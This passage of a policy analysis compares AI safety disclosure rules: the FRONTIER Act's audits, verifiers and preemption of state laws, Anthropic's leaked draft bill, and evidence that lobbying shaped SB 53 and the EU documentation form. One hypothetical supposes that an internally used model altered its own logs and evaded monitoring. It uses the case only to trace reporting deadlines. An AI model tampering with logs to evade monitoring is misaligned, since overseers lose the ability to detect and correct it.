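The bill would bring back outside audits, which legislators had removed from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Every large developer would need one each year, and the auditor could read the unredacted versions of everything the developer published. The definition of a large developer would include any company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, even if its revenue was far below SB 53's threshold.

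To guard against leaks, the sponsors let a developer make auditors work on its premises, restrict their notes and stop them from removing or copying material. These limits answer most of the trade-secret objection to audits. An auditor might still remember something valuable, but a company takes a similar risk with its own lawyers and accountants.

For the largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether their safety measures were adequate, and report at least every six months. The developer would publish a redacted copy of each report. If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. None of the state laws contains a procedure like this, and the proposal has no equivalent for a developer's own framework and transparency reports.

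Suppose again that staff at a very large developer discover on 1 March that a model used only inside the company has altered its own logs. If they immediately conclude that this shows materially increased catastrophic risk, they would have to report it by 4 March, rather than by 16 March as in California. If they decide that it does not, the Under Secretary would still receive a summary of the company's assessment, normally within three months, and would have to review it.

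The verifier would have a right to see the full assessment and would cover internal use in its next report. The company would then have 30 days to publish a redacted version. The public could learn within about seven months that a model used internally had evaded monitoring, if the verifier thought this worth reporting and the company could not justify redacting it. Under SB 53, the public might never learn which company was involved.

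The bill's public-records exemption covers the verifiers' reports but, apparently by mistake, not the unredacted frameworks, incident reports or internal-use summaries that developers would send to the same official. The federal Freedom of Information Act's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information would probably cover much of this material. Still, developers could reasonably ask for an express exemption, as they could have under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act.

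### Overriding the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the clause's targets. AB 2013 would probably survive, because the clause covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk.

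The July version is narrower than the June draft, which would have blocked state regulation of AI development more generally. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of its sweeping effect on state law. But the July version has no three-year limit, so its override of state law would last until Congress repealed it.

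The exchange looks favourable for disclosure in the long run, since federal officials would see more than California's do now. But the bill gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a framework and the Under Secretary six months to set up a system for incident reports, while its override of state laws has no such delay. For up to a year, a large developer might have no enforceable state or federal duty to publish a framework. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

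The arrangement also depends heavily on the Under Secretary. If that official received all the unredacted documents but did not read them carefully, states could not respond with their own disclosure rules. State attorneys general could sue developers under the federal act if they opted in, but only to enforce the federal standard.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic gave a competing draft bill to a small number of congressional offices, and *Politico* published it on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but would not have needed a licence, and they would have had 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

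Public criticism of the draft focused mostly on the override and on how hard it would be for the government to block a dangerous model, with little discussion of redactions or confidential filings. But the rules for evaluators also affect confidentiality, because the public and the government rely on evaluators to read material they cannot see. Hashim reports Bullock's warning that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". An auditor chosen for that reason would be unlikely to question a redaction. Hashim also criticises the draft for never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators.

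Anthropic had been more protective of state law in June. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the wording of the override. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

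Cimino said states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model, but that it made sense for national standards to govern incident reports and what developers tell the public about their tests. The promised revision would therefore probably still override the main parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act in dispute. Whether that would reduce transparency depends on what the federal standard requires. Cimino had made a "very strong federal standard" the condition for an override, and Mowshowitz did not think the leaked draft met it.

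In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. These resident evaluators could see far more than readers of any published framework, without relying on a company's summary. How much the public learned would depend on whether the law let the evaluators publish their findings. Developers had opposed giving outside evaluators that right in their joint paper on the EU Code.

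On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the leaked text and that his team had gone further than it was meant to in answering requests from congressional offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

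## How far the changes can be traced to lobbying

Lobbying probably explains much of what California's legislators removed from SB 53 and what the EU's drafters removed from the Model Documentation Form, but the evidence is incomplete in both places. In California, committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill to accommodate its opponents, but did not say which opponents had asked for which changes. In Europe, the companies' requests are on file, but the drafters did not explain why they granted so many of them.

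### What counts as evidence

Four kinds of evidence would support a claim that lobbying caused a change:

- A company or trade group asked for the change before legislators or drafters made it.
- The new text closely matches the request, especially in details that a drafter would be unlikely to choose independently.
- Someone who took part in the negotiations confirms that the request was the reason.
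- No other explanation accounts for the change as well.

A match between what a company requested and what the law ended up saying is, on its own, weak evidence that lobbying caused the change. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can suit one group without that group having captured the regulator. Showing capture also requires more than showing that lobbying changed the law. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. If a company persuades legislators to remove a real security risk, its lobbying has changed the law, but the change does not meet this definition.

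One change to SB 53 nearly passes all four tests. In July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked for safety frameworks to exclude certain kinds of risk, including "publicly available data, nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation", presumably a slip for federal operations. In September, legislators excluded information that is already public, harm the model did not materially contribute to, and lawful federal activity. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed new exemptions among the changes made for opponents. SB 1047 had similar exclusions for public information and immaterial contributions, so Wiener's office may have taken some of the wording from that bill, but the coalition's request is the most likely reason those exclusions returned.

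The removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections is harder to trace to lobbying. In the July letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition objected to calling contractors "employees", but suggested a new term, "covered person", that would protect both employees and contractors. Legislators instead dropped contractors, going further than the coalition had requested in writing. Companies may have asked for more in private. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal proprietary information.

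### Open and closed records

California's committee analyses quote only parts of the letters from supporters and opponents. If an analysis contains no objection to a provision, an opponent may still have objected in a passage that staff left out, or in a meeting.

The San Francisco Public Press tried to fill this gap by requesting legislative records on SB 53. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that dozens of organisations and companies had sent to other committees. It released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption in the state's Legislative Open Records Act that allows but does not require the legislature to withhold them.

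Wiener said just after the bill passed that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson later declined to name the people and organisations involved. But his staff confirmed that he had held discussions with TechNet before the vote and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance", which could cover anything from explaining how a company tests its models to supplying draft wording.

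New York does not disclose the details of chapter-amendment talks, the San Francisco Public Press reports, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed which parts of the rewritten RAISE Act. Companies must register their lobbying, however, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), Anthropic first registered there in July 2025. Its registered lobbying therefore came too late to affect the bill that passed in June, but could have affected the December deal to amend it.

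The EU is more open, partly because of Germany's lobby register. People can also request documents from EU institutions, and Corporate Europe Observatory has obtained some about lobbying on AI rules. But neither source covers what developers told the Code's drafters in their separate workshops. Minutes of those workshops would be the most useful missing record.

### Lobbying expenditure in California

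There is no public figure for what each company spent on SB 53. California's lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and its total spending, but not how much it spent on each bill.

Google spent more than $3.5 million lobbying California in 2025, Anthropic more than $200,000 and OpenAI more than $155,000, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Google had spent $10 million in 2024, when it was fighting both AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. OpenAI first lobbied the state that year, spending nearly $140,000.

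The San Francisco Public Press describes Anthropic's $200,000 as spending to influence SB 53. The figure appears to be the company's total for the year, so Anthropic probably spent less on the bill.

These sums are a poor guide to who changed the text. Anthropic outspent OpenAI and endorsed the bill, while Google, which spent far more than either, does not seem to have published a letter on it. Much of the money also went towards lobbying on other issues. *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* (Wu, 2025) reports that technology companies spent at least $2.5 million lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025, and that blocking rules on data centres' energy use was one of their biggest wins. Wiener added the disclosure duties to SB 53 only on 8 July, so little of that money can have been aimed at them.

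Election spending is separate from lobbying. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs that mostly support California candidates friendly to the industry. Spending on that scale may make legislators more cautious, but it produces no request that anyone could compare with a draft bill.

### Research on industry influence

Academic studies give some idea of how companies influence policy and how hard that influence is to measure, but they cannot establish why a particular clause changed.

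Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. In 15 of them, experts named agenda-setting as a way industry influences US policy, and in 13 they named direct advocacy. Nine interviews covered "information management", which includes withholding facts about models and how companies build them. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were worried about its influence.

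A former congressional staffer told the researchers that large companies may want a law to codify what they already do, because they would have to do little more to comply while their competitors would have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this explanation, but it also fits the company's stated concern about competitors cutting back on safety.

The study offers informed opinions about how lobbying works, but no evidence that lobbying changed the four instruments. The researchers found some interviewees through personal referrals and contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They also finished the study before any of the instruments was final.

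Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for 27 tactics in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. The result evidently depends heavily on how researchers choose the articles. It also depends on who reads them. Before discussing their answers, the two annotators agreed completely on 21 articles and shared no tactics on 35. The researchers state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

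Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 written comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies prevail by overwhelming officials with technical material, at least in public comments. The study did not cover private meetings or test whether the comments changed anything.

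Earlier research on how much lobbying influences federal rules is mixed. Some of the studies that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence. Others, which used computers to analyse large numbers of comments, found at best weak links between requests and final rules. An analysis of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, so a citation to a trade group's comment is not evidence that the group got its way. All this research concerns federal agencies, which must consider the comments they receive. Legislators have no such duty, which makes their reasons harder to study.

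### Other explanations

In California, the most plausible explanation other than lobbying is fear of a second veto. SB 53 had enough votes, and the Assembly committee had approved even the stricter July version 10–0. Wiener was probably most worried about Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier.

However, Newsom's veto message did not criticise SB 1047's audits or disclosure duties, so it does not explain why Wiener would give up those parts of SB 53. Lobbying also contributed to the fear of a veto. The San Francisco Public Press counts 165 industry-side opponents of SB 1047, and OpenAI and the Consumer Technology Association both wrote to Newsom in August 2025 while SB 53 was pending. If Wiener weakened the bill because he expected companies to persuade the governor, lobbying still caused the change, though less directly.

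The expert working group's advice explains less of what changed. Its report supports the trade groups' request for caution about specific vulnerabilities, and might have encouraged legislators to ask for less detail. But the group also favoured outside evaluation and broad whistleblower protection, and legislators cut back both in September.

Legislators may also have wanted to avoid helping attackers, regardless of what companies told them. There is good evidence that they took this risk seriously: in July, they exempted incident reports from public-records requests on safety grounds, though no opponent is on record as having asked for this. But the July text also required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, so legislators were already thinking about security and had considered redactions sufficient. No public event over the next seven weeks obviously explains why they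 would change their minds.

Finally, the bill's sponsors may have given up detail to get the bill passed. This explanation largely overlaps with the lobbying one, since somebody has to want the concession. It is unclear what the sponsors received in return. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill after the changes. Anthropic endorsed it and Newsom signed it, but neither has said that the changes were the reason.

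### Three changes compared

The table applies the four tests to two changes in California and one in the EU.

| Change | Earlier request | Match | Testimony | Best alternative explanation | Evidence for lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California makes internal-use assessments confidential | None on record | Nothing to compare | Committee staff list it among changes made for opponents | Legislators saw the danger of exposing unreleased models | Moderate |
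| California drops audits | Objections from two trade groups in August | Close | Committee staff list it among changes made for opponents | Too few qualified auditors | Fairly strong |
| EU drafters ask for less technical documentation | Detailed requests in February 2025 | Close on some items, partial on most others | None | Drafters wanted a simpler form that stayed within the AI Act | Moderate |

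The evidence linking the change on internal-use assessments to lobbying comes almost entirely from the committee's list of changes made for opponents. The list is good evidence, but not every item fits that description equally well. It also includes the higher revenue threshold, although the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had argued against defining the bill's scope by developer size.

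It is even harder to say who asked for confidential filing. The three trade groups that wrote to Wiener in September complained about the new filings, which suggests they had not just won the arrangement they wanted, though they may have privately objected to publication. Anthropic is another possibility because it was advising Wiener's office. In its letter of support, it listed the confidential summaries among the bill's requirements without objecting to them, but there is no evidence that it proposed them.

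The evidence on audits is stronger because the objections came before the change. The Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Alliance criticised the audits in August, and legislators removed them on 2 September, 12 days after the alliance's letter. The audits may also have been fairly easy to give up, since they came from the Assembly committee rather than Wiener's own text.

The shortage of auditors is a poor alternative explanation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already addressed it in July by delaying the first audits until 2030, and nothing on record suggests that the outlook for the auditing market had worsened by September. New York's legislators had also removed audits from the RAISE Act in June, after a coalition that included the Business Software Alliance objected to them.

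It is less certain that trade secrets were the reason. The alliance warned that auditors might see them, but both groups also argued that the field lacked standards and experienced auditors. The committee did not record which argument persuaded legislators, so the change to the audits is evidence that lobbying succeeded, but weaker evidence that lobbying for confidentiality did.

The requests about the EU documentation form are unusually specific. Microsoft, Google and the developers' joint paper named individual items in February 2025, and the drafters published the third draft in March. Of the eight items compared earlier, the drafters met the companies' request on three, partly met it on four and refused it on one. They are unlikely to have chosen so many of the same items by chance.

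The drafters might have removed some of the items even without lobbying. The AI Act does not mention the location of data workers, for example, so a careful lawyer could have objected to that item without prompting from Google. The drafters also gave the most relief to developers of ordinary models, as one would expect if they mainly wanted to make compliance easier for smaller companies. But the Act does require test results for ordinary models, so the legal explanation does not account for the change to that item.

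The drafters' earlier concession on publishing model reports is easier to attribute to lobbying than any of these changes, because the drafters said they made it in response to developers' objections.
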